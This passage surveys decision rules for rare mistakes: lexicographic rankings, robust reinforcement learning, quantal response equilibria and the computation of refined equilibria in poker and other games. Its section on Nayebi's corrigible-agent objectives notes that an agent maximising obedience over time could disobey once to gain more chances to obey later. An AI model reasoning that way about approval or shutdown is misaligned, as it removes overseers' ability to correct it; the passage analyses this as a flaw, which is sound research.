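Later researchers found shortcomings in value-based learning with thresholds and turned to *projection*, which changes a policy only in directions that don't harm higher-ranked objectives, according to *LexiSafe* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026). *LPPG-RL* (2025) develops a faster projection method. *LexiSafe* trains on recorded data, for machines such as cars that can't safely learn by trial and error. It first minimises safety costs, then maximises reward while keeping those costs within a set limit. Yang and colleagues report fewer violations and better performance than existing methods. The limit makes this looser than a strict ranking, because the program may accept some extra safety cost for more reward.

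A reward can also be called lexicographic without putting the primary objectives first. *EvoIdeator* (2026) trains a language model to propose scientific ideas and scores each idea on nine yes-or-no criteria, five primary and four secondary. An idea that meets at least four primary criteria earns one point for each primary criterion it meets. Any other idea earns one point for every criterion it meets, primary or secondary. An idea that meets all five primary criteria therefore earns 5, while one that meets only three primary criteria and all four secondary criteria earns 7. The secondary criteria also never break a tie between two ideas that meet all the primary ones.

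### Noisy estimates leave no exact ties

Like the Go and chess programs, a learner that works with estimates almost never sees an exact tie, so under a strict ranking only the first objective would affect its choices. *Towards Blackwell Optimality* (Boone and Tuynman, 2025) gives an example with two policies. One earns 2 per step on average and the other earns 2 + θ, where θ is unknown. If θ is zero, the bias favours the first policy, but if θ is slightly positive, the second is better in the long run. The learner can't confirm a tie, because no statistical test can establish that θ is exactly zero.

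Boone and Tuynman use a tolerance that shrinks as data accumulate. After $t$ observations, the program treats differences up to $t^{-1/4}$ as ties. Sampling errors typically shrink faster, at about $t^{-1/2}$. After 10,000 observations, the tolerance is 0.1 and the typical error is around 0.01. After 100 million, the tolerance is 0.01 and the typical error is around 0.0001. With enough data, true ties therefore stay within the tolerance and real differences exceed it. Boone and Tuynman prove that the probability of recommending a wrong policy goes to zero. In examples like theirs, however, the program can never certify that its current recommendation is right.

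A fixed tolerance can also make the robot's choice depend on a route it doesn't use. Suppose three routes deliver 100%, 95% and 90% of parcels and break two, one and no vases respectively, and the robot treats any route within 6 percentage points of the best as tied with it. With all three routes open, the 100% and 95% routes tie, and the robot takes the 95% one because it breaks fewer vases. If the 100% route closes, the 95% and 90% routes tie, and the robot switches to the 90% one because it breaks none.

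### Ranking safety above usefulness

Some AI safety researchers want a ranking so that no amount of usefulness can compensate for a safety violation. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) proposes such a ranking for *corrigible* AI systems, which let people correct them or shut them down. The agent has five objectives, from highest to lowest priority: waiting for human approval, keeping the off switch working, telling the truth, avoiding irreversible effects, and doing its task.

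Nayebi implements the ranking as a weighted sum with weights $\alpha_1 > \dots > \alpha_5$. If the task reward lies between −$B$ and $B$, one of the conditions is

$$\alpha_4 > \frac{2B}{|c_{\min}|}\,\alpha_5.$$

The bound on weights applies here too. The task reward has a range of $2B$, and $|c_{\min}|$ is the smallest penalty for an irreversible effect that must override the task reward. If $B$ is 1 and the smallest penalty is 0.01, avoiding irreversible effects needs more than 200 times the weight of the task. If penalties can be arbitrarily small, no finite weight is enough.

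For a single decision, Nayebi proves that an agent with the correct weights and objectives always waits for approval, tells the truth and avoids irreversible effects. If the agent has learned the objectives imperfectly, the theorem gives an upper bound on the probability of a violation. When the agent's estimate of the irreversibility penalty can be wrong by η, this bound is above $4\eta/|c_{\min}|$, where $|c_{\min}|$ is the smallest amount that matters. The bound is informative only below 1, so the agent has to estimate the penalty to within a quarter of $|c_{\min}|$. Larger weights don't help, because they magnify the errors as well.

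The theorem for longer tasks has a more serious limitation. It requires

$$|c_{\min}|\,\alpha_4 - 2B\alpha_5 \;>\; \frac{2\gamma}{1-\gamma}\,\big(\alpha_1+\alpha_2+\alpha_3+\alpha_4+B\alpha_5\big).$$

The left side is less than $\alpha_4$, because $|c_{\min}|$ is at most 1. The sum in brackets is more than $4\alpha_4$, because the first three weights are all larger than the fourth. The condition can therefore hold only if $8\gamma/(1-\gamma)$ is below 1, that is, if γ is below 1/9. Such an agent values a reward one step away at less than a ninth of an immediate one, which rules out almost any long task. No choice of weights avoids this limit, although Nayebi suggests enlarging the gaps between the weights when γ is close to 1.

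The condition is so strict because later scores might outweigh a violation now. Replacing the weights with a true ranking wouldn't remove that problem, because an agent that maximises its total obedience over time could still disobey once if doing so gave it many more chances to obey later.

### When a tiny stake decides everything

Even with perfect information, a strict ranking lets the smallest difference on the first objective override every lower objective. If the robot slips 1% of the time at each decision in the hall but 0.9% of the time on the vase route, the vase route raises its chance of delivery by 0.0019 percentage points. A robot that ranks its actual probability of delivery first takes that route and breaks about 53,000 vases for each extra parcel it delivers.

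Shakerinava and colleagues express this attitude as an axiom called Safety First, under which any risk of an unsafe outcome, however small, is worse than any safe result. They acknowledge that rankings suit only objectives people would never trade off, and that such cases may be uncommon.

Ranking usefulness higher on the list is one partial remedy. *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (2026) describes an agent that minimises violations of norms before it maximises reward. A variant ranks reaching the goal above part of the compliance objective, so the agent looks for the most compliant path that reaches it.

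*Absolutist AI* (Barrington, 2023) keeps the constraint at the top of the list but makes it less sensitive to small expected harms. Barrington argues for absolute constraints because an AI system that concludes it should kill millions of people is much more likely to be misaligned than right. But almost every action, including driving to the supermarket, carries some risk of killing someone, so Barrington rounds the expected severity of a violation before comparing options. If the agent rounds expected deaths to the nearest 0.05, a 1% risk of killing one person counts as zero, and ordinary benefits can justify it. A one-in-a-million risk of killing a billion people still counts as 1,000 expected deaths, because the agent rounds the expectation, not the probability.

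Rounding has its own problems. In one of Barrington's examples, a man points a revolver at a woman, and one of its 100 chambers is loaded. If the loaded chamber comes up, pulling the trigger kills her but prevents many other deaths. If an empty one comes up, it only frightens her. The constraint would forbid him to pull if he knew the chamber was loaded, and he would have no reason to pull if he knew it was empty. But when he doesn't know, the 1% risk of killing her rounds to zero and he should pull. Barrington accepts this result as a consequence of treating small risks as permissible. An agent could also divide a forbidden risk into many permitted ones, so Barrington suggests rounding more finely once the agent has taken some risk.

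Rankings are therefore safest when the first objective is coarse, like a delivery that either succeeds or fails when the robot follows its plan. Exact ties are then common, so the lower objectives can affect the choice. When the first objective is a finely measured probability, the designer needs to specify how much of that probability a vase is worth. If a vase is worth 0.001 parcels, the robot would go through the hall. If the hall were closed, it would still choose the vase route over a ledge that loses one parcel in a hundred.

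## How should an agent choose when mistakes have a real size?

Vanishing trembles settle exact ties, but any real difference in payoff overrides them. Suppose the hall takes the delivery robot longer than the ledge, and the delay costs $c$ on every trip. If the robot slips with probability ε at each decision, as before, the two routes are worth

$$\text{ledge: } 1-\varepsilon, \qquad \text{hall: } 1-\varepsilon^2-c,$$

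so the hall is better when

$$c < \varepsilon - \varepsilon^2.$$

At ε = 0.05 the right-hand side is 0.0475, so the robot should accept a delay worth up to almost a twentieth of a delivery to avoid the ledge. But that value shrinks to zero with ε, so for any fixed positive $c$ the ledge eventually becomes the better route. With equal vanishing slips, the robot avoided the ledge when the routes tied, but a delay worth even a billionth of a parcel is enough to make it take the ledge on every trip.

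### Learning to stay away from a cliff

The cliff-walking task in Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto's textbook on reinforcement learning has the same structure. An agent crosses a grid 12 squares wide and 4 high, from the bottom left corner to the bottom right. The squares between those two corners are a cliff. The agent loses 1 point for each step, or 100 points for stepping into the cliff, which also returns it to the start. The shortest path runs along the edge of the cliff and takes 13 steps, while a path along the top row takes 17.

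Sutton and Barto compare two algorithms that learn a value $Q(s,a)$ for each move $a$ in each square $s$. In both cases the agent explores, making a random move 10% of the time and the move with the highest value otherwise. After a move with reward $r$ that leads to square $s'$, each algorithm shifts its estimate towards a target:

$$\text{Q-learning: } r + \max_{a'} Q(s',a'), \qquad \text{SARSA: } r + Q(s',a'),$$

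where $a'$ in SARSA's target is the move the agent actually makes next, random or not. Q-learning therefore values the edge as if the agent would never make another random move, and it learns the shortest path. SARSA's values include the random moves, and it learns a longer path through the upper part of the grid.

During training, SARSA's agent earns about −25 per episode and Q-learning's about −50. The agent moves at random 10% of the time, and a quarter of those moves go in the fatal direction, so each dangerous square on the edge path carries a 2.5% chance of falling. With 11 such squares, about 24% of attempts end in a fall. If the agent stopped exploring after training, the edge path would earn −13 and the top row −17.

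If the exploration rate shrinks gradually to zero, SARSA stops avoiding the edge, and both algorithms converge to the edge path. Walking one row above the edge takes two extra steps, and by a rough calculation, the edge becomes the better choice once the exploration rate falls below about 0.75%.

UBC's *CPSC 422, Lecture 10* (2021) gives another example, a small grid with a penalty of 100 next to the direct route. SARSA learns to take the safer route when the agent makes its best-rated move 80% of the time. Its values for the moves it recommends range from 6.8 to 15.6, compared with 17.5 to 26.8 for Q-learning. The slides call SARSA's policy non-optimal, which is true only if the agent will stop making random moves.

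### An adversary that sometimes takes over

SARSA learns from whatever random moves occur in training. A designer who doesn't know what form the mistakes will take can plan for the worst ones instead. Tessler, Efroni and Mannor (2019), in *Action Robust Reinforcement Learning and Applications in Continuous Control*, define a decision process in which an adversary takes control at each step with probability α. If the agent follows policy $\pi$ and the adversary follows $\bar\pi$, the probability of action $a$ in state $s$ is

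$$(1-\alpha)\,\pi(a\mid s) + \alpha\,\bar\pi(a\mid s).$$

The agent chooses $\pi$ to maximise its total discounted reward, and the adversary chooses $\bar\pi$ to minimise it. Tessler and colleagues prove that the agent always has an optimal policy that does not randomise. They also define a version for continuous actions, such as the force on a joint, in which the adversary blends its own action into the agent's at every step with weight α. In this version, the agent may need to randomise. They liken the adversary's taking over to a sudden push, and its blending of actions to a constant force, such as unexpected extra weight.

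If the adversary can act only after the delivery robot has chosen a route, the most it can do is make the robot slip, so the ledge and the hall compare just as they do with random slips at rate α. The cliff walker can make harmless mistakes as well as fatal ones, so an adversary is much more dangerous to it than random moves are. Random moves at a rate of 10% send it over the edge in about a quarter of attempts, while an adversary with α = 0.1 always picks the fatal move and sends it over in more than two thirds.

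Tessler and colleagues tested both versions on robots in the physics simulator MuJoCo. They trained a neural network for the agent alongside one for the adversary, and used DDPG, a standard algorithm for continuous control, as the baseline. They first tuned the settings on Hopper, a one-legged jumping robot, with five training runs for each setting. They then tested the trained agents without an adversary, but with body masses not used in training. The version in which the adversary takes over worked best with α between 0.1 and 0.15. The blended version showed no clear pattern.

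With settings chosen on Hopper, both versions beat the baseline in most of the other environments. This held both when random actions sometimes replaced the agent's own and when nothing disturbed the agent. But in InvertedPendulum, where the agent balances a pole, the version with takeovers did worse than ordinary training. Tessler and colleagues suggest that the settings may not have suited this task, or that a strong adversary prevents the agent from learning by making it impossible to keep the pole up.

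Robustness does not explain why agents trained against an adversary did better without disturbances. No policy can beat the optimal policy for a world without errors, so the baseline must have fallen short of that optimum. Exploration seems to be part of the explanation. Agents trained with takeovers beat the baseline even without any other source of random moves, but this advantage disappeared when the adversary shaped the learning updates without acting during training. The experiments therefore show that training against an adversary can help a learner find better policies, but they do not show that caution never lowers performance when there are no errors.

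More recent work limits the size of each error instead of its frequency. Nie, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Action Robust Reinforcement Learning via Optimal Adversary Aware Policy Optimization*, let the adversary alter every action, but by no more than a fixed amount $d$. They avoid training a separate adversary by calculating the worst alteration inside the learning update:

$$Q_{\text{adv}}(s,a) = R(s,a) + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\min_{\|\delta\|\le d} Q_{\text{adv}}(s',a'+\delta)\Big].$$

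The algorithm also learns ordinary values, and the designer chooses how to weight performance with errors against performance without them. An update that improves one can harm the other, so one version of the algorithm removes the part of each update that conflicts with the other. Nie and colleagues report that their method makes policies more robust to several kinds of adversary while maintaining performance when there is no adversary.

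Limiting the size of errors can lead to very different choices from limiting their frequency. Suppose an error can push the delivery robot up to 5 centimetres sideways, and the robot corrects its course before the next one. A ledge with 6 centimetres to spare is then safe, while one with 4 centimetres is treated as certain to lose the parcel, however rare such a push is.

When several agents work together, the designer must also decide which agents make mistakes. *Empirical Study on Robustness and Resilience in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) considers cases where every agent errs with a small probability and cases where a single agent errs with a large probability. The mistaken action can be random, the worst according to the agent's current policy, or chosen by an adversary trained to do harm. In the most extreme case, the trained adversary controls one agent all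 the time, which is closer to sabotage than to a mistake.

### Errors that become rarer as they cost more

People make costly mistakes less often than cheap ones, but they do make them. McKelvey and Palfrey (1995), in *Quantal response equilibria for normal form games*, built this into a theory of games. In a *quantal response equilibrium*, players choose better actions more often, and correctly expect the others to do the same. In the most common version, the *logit* equilibrium, player $i$ chooses action $s$ with probability

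$$p_i(s) = \frac{e^{\lambda u_i(s,\,p_{-i})}}{\sum_{s'} e^{\lambda u_i(s',\,p_{-i})}},$$

where $u_i(s,p_{-i})$ is the expected payoff of $s$ when the others also make errors. This is the softmax form from entropy-regularised training, with λ equal to 1/β. At λ = 0, players choose at random. At λ = 5, an action that costs 0.1 more than the best one is 61% as likely as the best, and an action that costs 1 more is less than 1% as likely.

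Errors of this size can change which action is best. In the robots' game with the cellar door, the front is better than the back only if the partner goes to the front more than twice as often as to the cellar. At λ = 0 the partner uses all three doors equally, so the back is better, and it stays better until λ reaches about 0.11. Above that, slips to the cellar are rare enough that the front is better. As λ grows without limit, the probability that both robots go to the front approaches 1.

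In this game, the logit limit agrees with proper equilibrium and excludes the poor equilibrium that perfection allows. But Bernasconi, Marchesi and Trovò (2022), in *Last-iterate Convergence to Trembling-hand Perfect Equilibria*, give a game in which the limit is not even perfect. The entries are what Player 2 pays Player 1:

| | Left | Centre | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Top** | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
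| **Middle** | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| **Bottom** | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.2 |

Player 1 should never choose Bottom, because Middle always gives a higher payoff. Left and Right give Player 2 the same payoff against Top and Middle, but Left gives 0.4 less against Bottom, so Right weakly dominates Left. In the only perfect equilibrium, Player 2 chooses Centre two thirds of the time and Right one third. In the logit limit, Player 2 still chooses Centre two thirds of the time, but divides the rest equally between Left and Right.

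If $b$ is the probability of Bottom, Player 2 chooses Left $e^{-0.4\lambda b}$ times as often as Right. Bottom is a mistake that lowers Player 1's payoff, so $b$ shrinks exponentially as λ grows, and $\lambda b$ goes to zero. At λ = 60, Player 1 chooses Bottom about twice in 100,000 games, and Player 2 chooses Left 99.95% as often as Right. Player 1's mistakes become too rare before Player 2 becomes precise enough to respond to them. Under perfection and properness, by contrast, players respond fully to even the smallest chance of a mistake.

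The remedy is to add explicit trembles that shrink more slowly than the players' imprecision. Bernasconi and colleagues prove that this leads to an extensive-form perfect equilibrium in two-player zero-sum games. Hou, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *A Sequence-Form Path-Following Method for Selecting Normal-Form Perfect Equilibria*, use a similar construction for any number of players. Their players evaluate actions as if the others trembled with probabilities proportional to a number $t$, while

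$$\lambda = e^{1/t-1}-1.$$

At $t = 0.1$, λ is already about 8,100. If the probability of a tremble to Bottom is $0.01t$, or one in a thousand, Player 2 chooses Left only about 4% as often as Right, and this ratio falls towards zero as $t$ shrinks.

Where perfect and proper equilibrium allow several possibilities, the logit limit often allows fewer. In Hillas and Kohlberg's game, Player 1 loses the same amount of payoff by slipping to Middle as to Bottom, so the two slips are equally likely, and Player 2 chooses Left and Right half the time each. *Congestion, equilibrium and learning* (2007) finds a similar even split in a game where three players each pick one of two sides and want to be in the minority. If two players pick opposite sides, the third can't be in the minority and is indifferent, so any mixture by the third player is an equilibrium. Among the mixtures that give both sides positive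 probability, only the even one is a logit limit.

McKelvey and Palfrey also proved that, for generic payoffs, the logit formula selects a single Nash equilibrium. *S Equilibrium* (2023) illustrates the method, which follows a curve of logit equilibria from random play at λ = 0 to a Nash equilibrium as λ goes to infinity. The selected equilibrium can be worse for both players than another one. In Kajii and Morris's game adapted from Rubinstein, a player who chooses A earns 1 if the other also chooses A and −2 otherwise, while a player who chooses B earns 0. Against random play, A earns −0.5 on average, so the curve leads to both players choosing B. Both would earn more in the equilibrium where they choose A, which is also perfect and proper.

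The starting point also makes the selection sensitive to options that nobody uses in equilibrium. *Equilibrium notions and framing effects* (2010) follows the curve in a coordination game with an added outside option, and reports that the curve correctly predicts an effect that Nash equilibrium does not. This sensitivity is useful for predicting people's choices, but a designer may not want an unused option to determine what a program does.

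For prediction, there is no need to take the limit at all. Goeree, Holt and Palfrey (2005), in *Regular Quantal Response Equilibrium*, describe a general form of the theory in which the random errors in payoffs never vanish. A program can then estimate λ from an opponent's past play and choose the best reply. In "Up or Down?", Player 2's mistake is worth 1 to Player 1 after "up" and 2 after "down". If Player 2 errs according to the logit formula at each decision, Player 1 earns

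$$\text{up: } \frac{1}{1+e^{\lambda}}, \qquad \text{down: } \frac{2}{1+e^{2\lambda}}.$$

Going down is better when λ is below about 0.88, and going up is better above that. At λ = 0.5, going down earns 0.54 and going up earns 0.38. At λ = 2, going up earns more than three times as much as going down. Under properness, the agent goes up two thirds of the time, whatever the opponent's error rate.

The logit formula is an assumption about mistakes. Haile, Hortaçsu and Kosenok (2007) proved in *On the Empirical Content of Quantal Response Equilibrium* that quantal response equilibrium can explain any behaviour in any game in table form if the errors aren't restricted further. A good fit to past play is therefore weak evidence for the model unless the form of the errors was fixed in advance. A program that relies on the formula should also be tested on games that weren't used to estimate λ.

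### The price of preparing for mistakes

Preparing for mistakes costs something when none occur. If the delay in the hall costs the robot 0.02, the routes are worth:

| Actual slip rate | Ledge | Hall |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.98 |
| 1% | 0.99 | 0.9799 |
| 5% | 0.95 | 0.9775 |

The hall is better if the robot slips more than about 2.04% of the time. A designer who assumes a 5% slip rate when the true rate is 1% wrongly chooses the hall and loses about 0.01 per trip. One who assumes 1% when the true rate is 5% wrongly avoids the hall and loses 0.0275. The hall's value barely depends on the slip rate, so wrongly choosing it is the safer mistake.

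Estimating a slip rate near 2% takes a fair amount of data. The standard error is about 1.4 percentage points after 100 independent trials and about 0.44 after 1,000. But the designer doesn't always need a precise figure. If the rate is equally likely to be 1% or 5%, the ledge is worth 0.97 on average and the hall 0.9787, so the robot should take the hall.

Worst-case planning needs less information about the kind of mistake, but it can make the agent too cautious. Suppose the robot makes a steering error 5% of the time, and only one error in five is towards the drop or otherwise dangerous. Dangerous errors then happen 1% of the time, so the hall is worth a delay of at most 0.0099. Planning against an adversary with α = 0.05 treats every error as dangerous, so the robot would accept a delay of up to 0.0475. For any delay between those figures, it would take the slower route even though the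 actual risk doesn't justify it.

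## Can refined strategies be computed, and do they play better?

A designer who plans for mistakes that happen with a fixed, positive probability has to estimate that probability. Refinements based on vanishing mistakes need no estimate, but they take more work to compute, because computing them means finding the limit of the best strategies as the tremble ε shrinks to zero. Setting ε to exactly zero brings the tie back, and setting it to a small positive number can give the wrong answer.

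The declined gift is an easy case. Player 2 should end that game at once, and Player 1 needs a plan in case Player 2 fails to. If Player 2 makes this mistake with probability at least ε, the linear program for Player 1's probability $d$ of going down, which wins 1, becomes

$$\max\; (1-\varepsilon)\,v + \varepsilon\, d \quad \text{subject to} \quad v \le 0, \quad v \le d, \quad 0 \le d \le 1.$$

Every $d$ is optimal at ε = 0, but $d = 1$ is the only solution for any ε between 0 and 1, so the program can use any ε in that range.

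The delivery robot is a harder case if taking the hall delays it by 0.001. The hall is better at ε = 1%, but the ledge is better when ε is below about 0.1%. A program that tried only ε = 1% would return the wrong route.

Miltersen and Sørensen derived a formula for an ε small enough to give a quasi-perfect equilibrium, and Farina and Nicola Gatti later did the same for extensive-form perfection. The formulas are extremely conservative. The quasi-perfect formula gives an ε of around $10^{-5883}$ for a five-rank version of Leduc poker, a simplified game in which each player gets one private card and the dealer reveals one shared card. Standard floating-point arithmetic can't represent a positive number below about $10^{-324}$, and storing ε as an exact fraction makes every step of the calculation slow.

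Taking the limit too early also loses information. Game-solving programs usually store the probability of each whole sequence of moves. Ganzfried illustrates the problem with the stop-or-continue game. In the perturbed version, the player moves on with probability $\varepsilon/(1+\varepsilon)$, and moves on and then takes the 1 with probability $\varepsilon/(1+\varepsilon)^2$. Both probabilities go to zero, so their limits don't determine what the player should do after moving on. The second divided by the first is $1/(1+\varepsilon)$, which goes to 1, so the player should take the 1. The program therefore has to calculate this ratio before taking the limit.

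### Testing whether an answer will last

In 2018, Farina, Gatti and Sandholm, in *Practical exact algorithm for trembling-hand equilibrium refinements in games*, found a way to avoid tiny values of ε. They define a *trembling linear program* as one whose entries are polynomials in ε:

$$\max\; c(\varepsilon)^\top x \quad\text{subject to}\quad A(\varepsilon)\,x = b(\varepsilon), \quad x \ge 0.$$

The simplex method solves such a program, for a given ε, by choosing a *basis*. This is a set of variables that may differ from zero, and the constraints then determine their values as functions of ε. A basis is *stable* if it remains optimal for every small enough positive ε. Once a program has a stable basis, it can let ε go to zero in those functions and read off the refined strategy. The algorithm works as follows:

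1. Solve the linear program at a moderate value, such as ε = 1/10.
2. Test whether the resulting basis is stable.
3. If it isn't, halve ε and solve again.

To test the basis, the program computes the expressions that must be non-negative for it to be optimal. It expands each one in powers of ε and finds the first nonzero coefficient, which determines the sign of the whole expression when ε is very small.

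With a delay of $c$, the hall's advantage over the ledge is

$$(1-\varepsilon^2-c) - (1-\varepsilon) = -c + \varepsilon - \varepsilon^2.$$

If $c$ is 0.001, the first coefficient is negative. At ε = 1/10 the solver returns the hall, which fails the test, so the program keeps halving ε. At ε = 1/1280 the solver returns the ledge, which passes. If $c$ is zero, the first nonzero coefficient is the +1 in front of ε, so the hall passes on the first attempt.

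Farina and colleagues prove that both the number of halvings and the work in each round grow at most polynomially with the size of the game. In five-rank Leduc poker, their program stopped at ε = 1/2560 and took about 7 seconds to find a quasi-perfect equilibrium. Solving with the formula's ε took 28 minutes, and an older method that treats ε as a symbol hadn't finished after six hours. With nine ranks, their program took 52 seconds for a quasi-perfect equilibrium and 23 minutes for an extensive-form perfect one, compared with 5 seconds for an ordinary equilibrium.

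The two refinements differ so much in computing time partly because ε enters their linear programs in different places. The minimums for extensive-form perfection depend on the probability of the player's earlier moves, which puts ε in the matrix $A$, where it causes the most numerical trouble. The minimums for quasi-perfection don't depend on that probability, so ε appears only in $b$ and $c$.

One-sided quasi-perfection, in which only the opponent trembles, puts ε in the objective alone, as in the program for the declined gift. The constraints then stay the same as ε shrinks, so the solver can start each round from the previous solution. Farina and Sandholm measured how much time this saves. For the first player, the program took:

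| Game | Endpoints | One-sided | Quasi-perfect | Extensive-form perfect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leduc poker, 13 ranks | 98,956 | 8 s | 43 s | 96 s |
| Liar's dice | 147,420 | 27 s | 138 s | 662 s |
| Libratus endgame | 21.6 million | 19 min 36 s | failed | failed |

In liar's dice, players make claims about dice that not every player can see, and challenge claims they doubt. The endgame comes from the 2017 match in which the program Libratus beat top professionals at two-player no-limit poker, although Farina and Sandholm allowed fewer bet sizes than Libratus did. The failures were numerical. One solver crashed, and another couldn't invert a matrix.

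Farina and Sandholm found that the one-sided version was roughly four to five times faster to compute than a quasi-perfect equilibrium. The speedup was smaller for the second player in Leduc poker, at 2.2 times with 13 ranks. All the refinements still took ten to a hundred times longer to compute than finding any equilibrium with a commercial solver.

### Approximate methods for larger games

Linear programming becomes impractical for very large games, even without refinements. Most large poker programs instead use methods that improve the strategy a little with each pass over the game tree. The best known is *counterfactual regret minimisation* (CFR). At each information set, CFR tracks each action's *regret*, meaning how much more the player would have won by always choosing that action there, and shifts play towards actions with high regret. In two-player zero-sum games, the average strategy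 approaches a Nash equilibrium.

CFR weights the regrets at each information set by the probability that chance and the opponent's moves lead there. If only a rare mistake by the opponent leads there, the weight is close to zero, and a bad plan there can go uncorrected for a long time. One remedy is to give every action a fixed minimum probability ξ, so that the players keep reaching every part of the game tree. Farina, Christian Kroer and Sandholm adapted CFR in this way.

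Kroer, Farina and Sandholm (2017), in *Smoothing Method for Approximate Extensive-Form Perfect Equilibrium*, did the same for a gradient-based method. They tested it on Leduc poker with ten cards and measured the largest regret at any information set, assuming play had reached it. Without trembles, the gradient method and a fast version of CFR both had a largest regret about a hundred times the new method's. The trembles barely slowed early convergence to equilibrium.

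Choosing ξ involves a trade-off. With three actions and ξ = 0.1, a player must choose the two worse actions at least 20% of the time, which lowers the player's payoff. At ξ = 0.001, play reaches some branches so rarely that learning there is very slow. Kroer and colleagues got the best results with ξ between 0.005 and 0.01. Even then, the method approaches an equilibrium of the perturbed game, not a true refinement.

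Bernasconi and colleagues used their combination of logit-style imprecision and slower-shrinking trembles to build the first method of this kind that provably converges to an exact extensive-form perfect equilibrium. The imprecision acts as regularisation and gives the game a single equilibrium at each stage, so the program has one smooth path to follow. The program can also make every update locally as it passes through the tree.

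In tests on small card games, its average regret across information sets was orders of magnitude lower than CFR's. It did less well on the usual measure, which is how much players could gain by deviating from the start of the game. On that measure, it beat CFR in Kuhn poker, which uses three cards, roughly matched it in Leduc poker, and lost to it in Goofspiel, where players bid for prize cards with their own cards. Bernasconi and colleagues leave open how fast the strategy approaches a perfect equilibrium.

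### How hard is the problem in theory?

An algorithm runs in *polynomial time* if the time it takes grows no faster than some fixed power of the input size. For two-player zero-sum game trees in which players forget nothing, Ganzfried lists polynomial-time algorithms for sequential, quasi-perfect, extensive-form perfect, normal-form proper, quasi-proper, one-sided quasi-perfect and observable perfect equilibrium. Ganzfried added extensive-form proper equilibrium in November 2026, and credits ChatGPT with a substantial role in developing the theorem and its proof.

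The new algorithm limits a player's probabilities at each decision to the proportions $1, \varepsilon, \varepsilon^2, \dots$ in some order, or to a mixture of such orders. A best reply within these limits gives the larger shares to the better actions, as properness requires. Ten actions can come in 3,628,800 orders, but the program covers them all with a ten-by-ten table of variables whose rows and columns have equal sums. The equilibrium conditions then form a system of linear equations with polynomials in ε as coefficients. Ganzfried proves that a basis that works at

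$$\varepsilon_0 = \frac{1}{2H+2}, \qquad H = R!\,\big((D+1)\,C\big)^R$$

also works for every smaller positive ε. Here $R$ is the number of equations, $D$ the highest power of ε, and $C$ a bound on the coefficients. With only 1,000 equations, $\varepsilon_0$ is already below $10^{-2567}$. The number of digits grows slowly enough for the theorem, but Ganzfried doesn't claim that the method is fast in practice.

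When the game isn't zero-sum, finding even an ordinary equilibrium is hard. With two players, the problem is complete for a class called PPAD. A solution always exists, but no polynomial-time algorithm for finding one is known. In February 2026, Zhang and colleagues showed that finding a normal-form proper equilibrium of a two-player game tree is in the same class. This was difficult because there are so many complete plans to rank. A player with 30 yes-or-no decisions has more than a billion.

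Zhang and colleagues sort individual mistakes instead of whole plans. Suppose each of the 30 decisions has a correct option and a mistake, and a plan's total loss is the sum of the losses from its mistakes. The program sorts the 30 mistakes by loss and makes the one with the smallest loss with probability $\varepsilon$, the next with probability $\varepsilon^2$, and so on. Zhang and colleagues prove that, for small enough $\varepsilon$, some distribution over all the plans produces the mistakes with these probabilities and satisfies the definition of properness.

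This shortcut depends on the game's tree structure. Finding a proper equilibrium is NP-hard in *polytope games*, where a player's plans can be the corners of any region that linear constraints describe. So no polynomial-time algorithm exists for these games unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt.

The proof uses the problem of deciding whether a list of whole numbers splits into two groups with equal sums. Zhang and colleagues build a two-player game in which every equal split is a mistake for Player 1 that loses slightly less than a benchmark mistake. A proper equilibrium makes any equal split far more likely than the benchmark, so Player 2 responds with one action if an equal split exists and with the other if none does. Anyone who could compute a proper equilibrium could therefore tell whether the list splits equally.

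*Potential games*, in which one function tracks every player's gain from deviating, always have an equilibrium without randomisation. Anagnostides and colleagues (first posted November 2025) show that, for games in table form, finding a perfect or proper equilibrium of this kind is as hard as finding an ordinary one. Both problems are complete for PLS, a class of problems about finding a local optimum through step-by-step improvements. They also show how to find perfect equilibria in polynomial time in some routing games where all drivers share a start and destination.

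If players simply take turns switching to their best replies, though, in some potential games they reach an ordinary equilibrium quickly but need exponentially many steps to reach a perfect one, and in others the reverse is true.

For equilibria with randomisation, Anagnostides and colleagues have a more discouraging result. In some three-player games with a common payoff, strategies that satisfy the perfection condition for

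$$\varepsilon = 2^{-2^n},$$

where $n$ grows with the size of the game, can still be far from every exact perfect equilibrium. At $n = 10$ this is already about $10^{-308}$. The moderate values of ε that worked in zero-sum poker are therefore no guide to games with three players.

### Do refined strategies win more against weak opponents?

Libratus used no refinement when it beat the professionals, as Farina and colleagues note, so a program can play extremely well without one. The practical question is how much more a refined strategy wins than an unrefined one when the opponent makes mistakes.

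In 2014, Čermák, Bošanský and Lisý, in *Practical Performance of Refinements of Nash Equilibria in Extensive-Form Zero-Sum Games*, measured this against a useful yardstick. For a known opponent strategy $y$, they calculated the best equilibrium strategy by solving

$$\max_x\; x^\top U y \quad\text{subject to}\quad \min_{y'}\; x^\top U y' = v,$$

where $U$ holds the payoffs and $v$ is the value of the game. Replacing the maximum with a minimum gave the worst equilibrium strategy. Any refinement has to score somewhere between the two, so the gap shows how much tie-breaking could possibly matter against that opponent.

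They compared an unrefined equilibrium with an undominated, a quasi-perfect and a normal-form proper equilibrium. They found the undominated equilibrium by solving the program above for an opponent who chooses at random, so this refinement needs only one extra linear program. The games were six-card Leduc poker, four-card Goofspiel and small randomly generated games. The opponents were partly trained CFR strategies, quantal response players and a program that searches by random sampling.

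The gap between the best and worst equilibria was significant, and the refinements usually came close to the best. In poker, all three refinements did better than the unrefined strategy against every kind of opponent, but they hardly differed from one another. With an ante of 1, the largest difference between any two refinements was 0.00006 against CFR, 0.008 against the sampling program and 0.03 against quantal response players. The 0.03 difference came from very erratic players, against whom the undominated strategy was nearly optimal, as expected from the way it is calculated. In the random games, the undominated strategy fell behind the other two as the quantal response players became more accurate.

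In Goofspiel, even the best refinement earned less than it could have against the sampling program. That program chose the right actions but mixed them in the wrong proportions, and quasi-perfection and properness assume a different kind of mistake. In random games where players never saw any of each other's moves, the best and worst equilibria earned the same, so a refinement could not improve the result.

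Čermák and colleagues conclude that the undominated equilibrium is good enough for practical use. Farina and colleagues object that this need not hold beyond small games and particular models of mistakes. In poker, few strategies are dominated, because the opponent can nearly always make some later mistake that would justify a strange choice. Čermák and colleagues found a similar pattern in somewhat larger versions of Leduc poker and Goofspiel, but they tested only the undominated refinement in those games.

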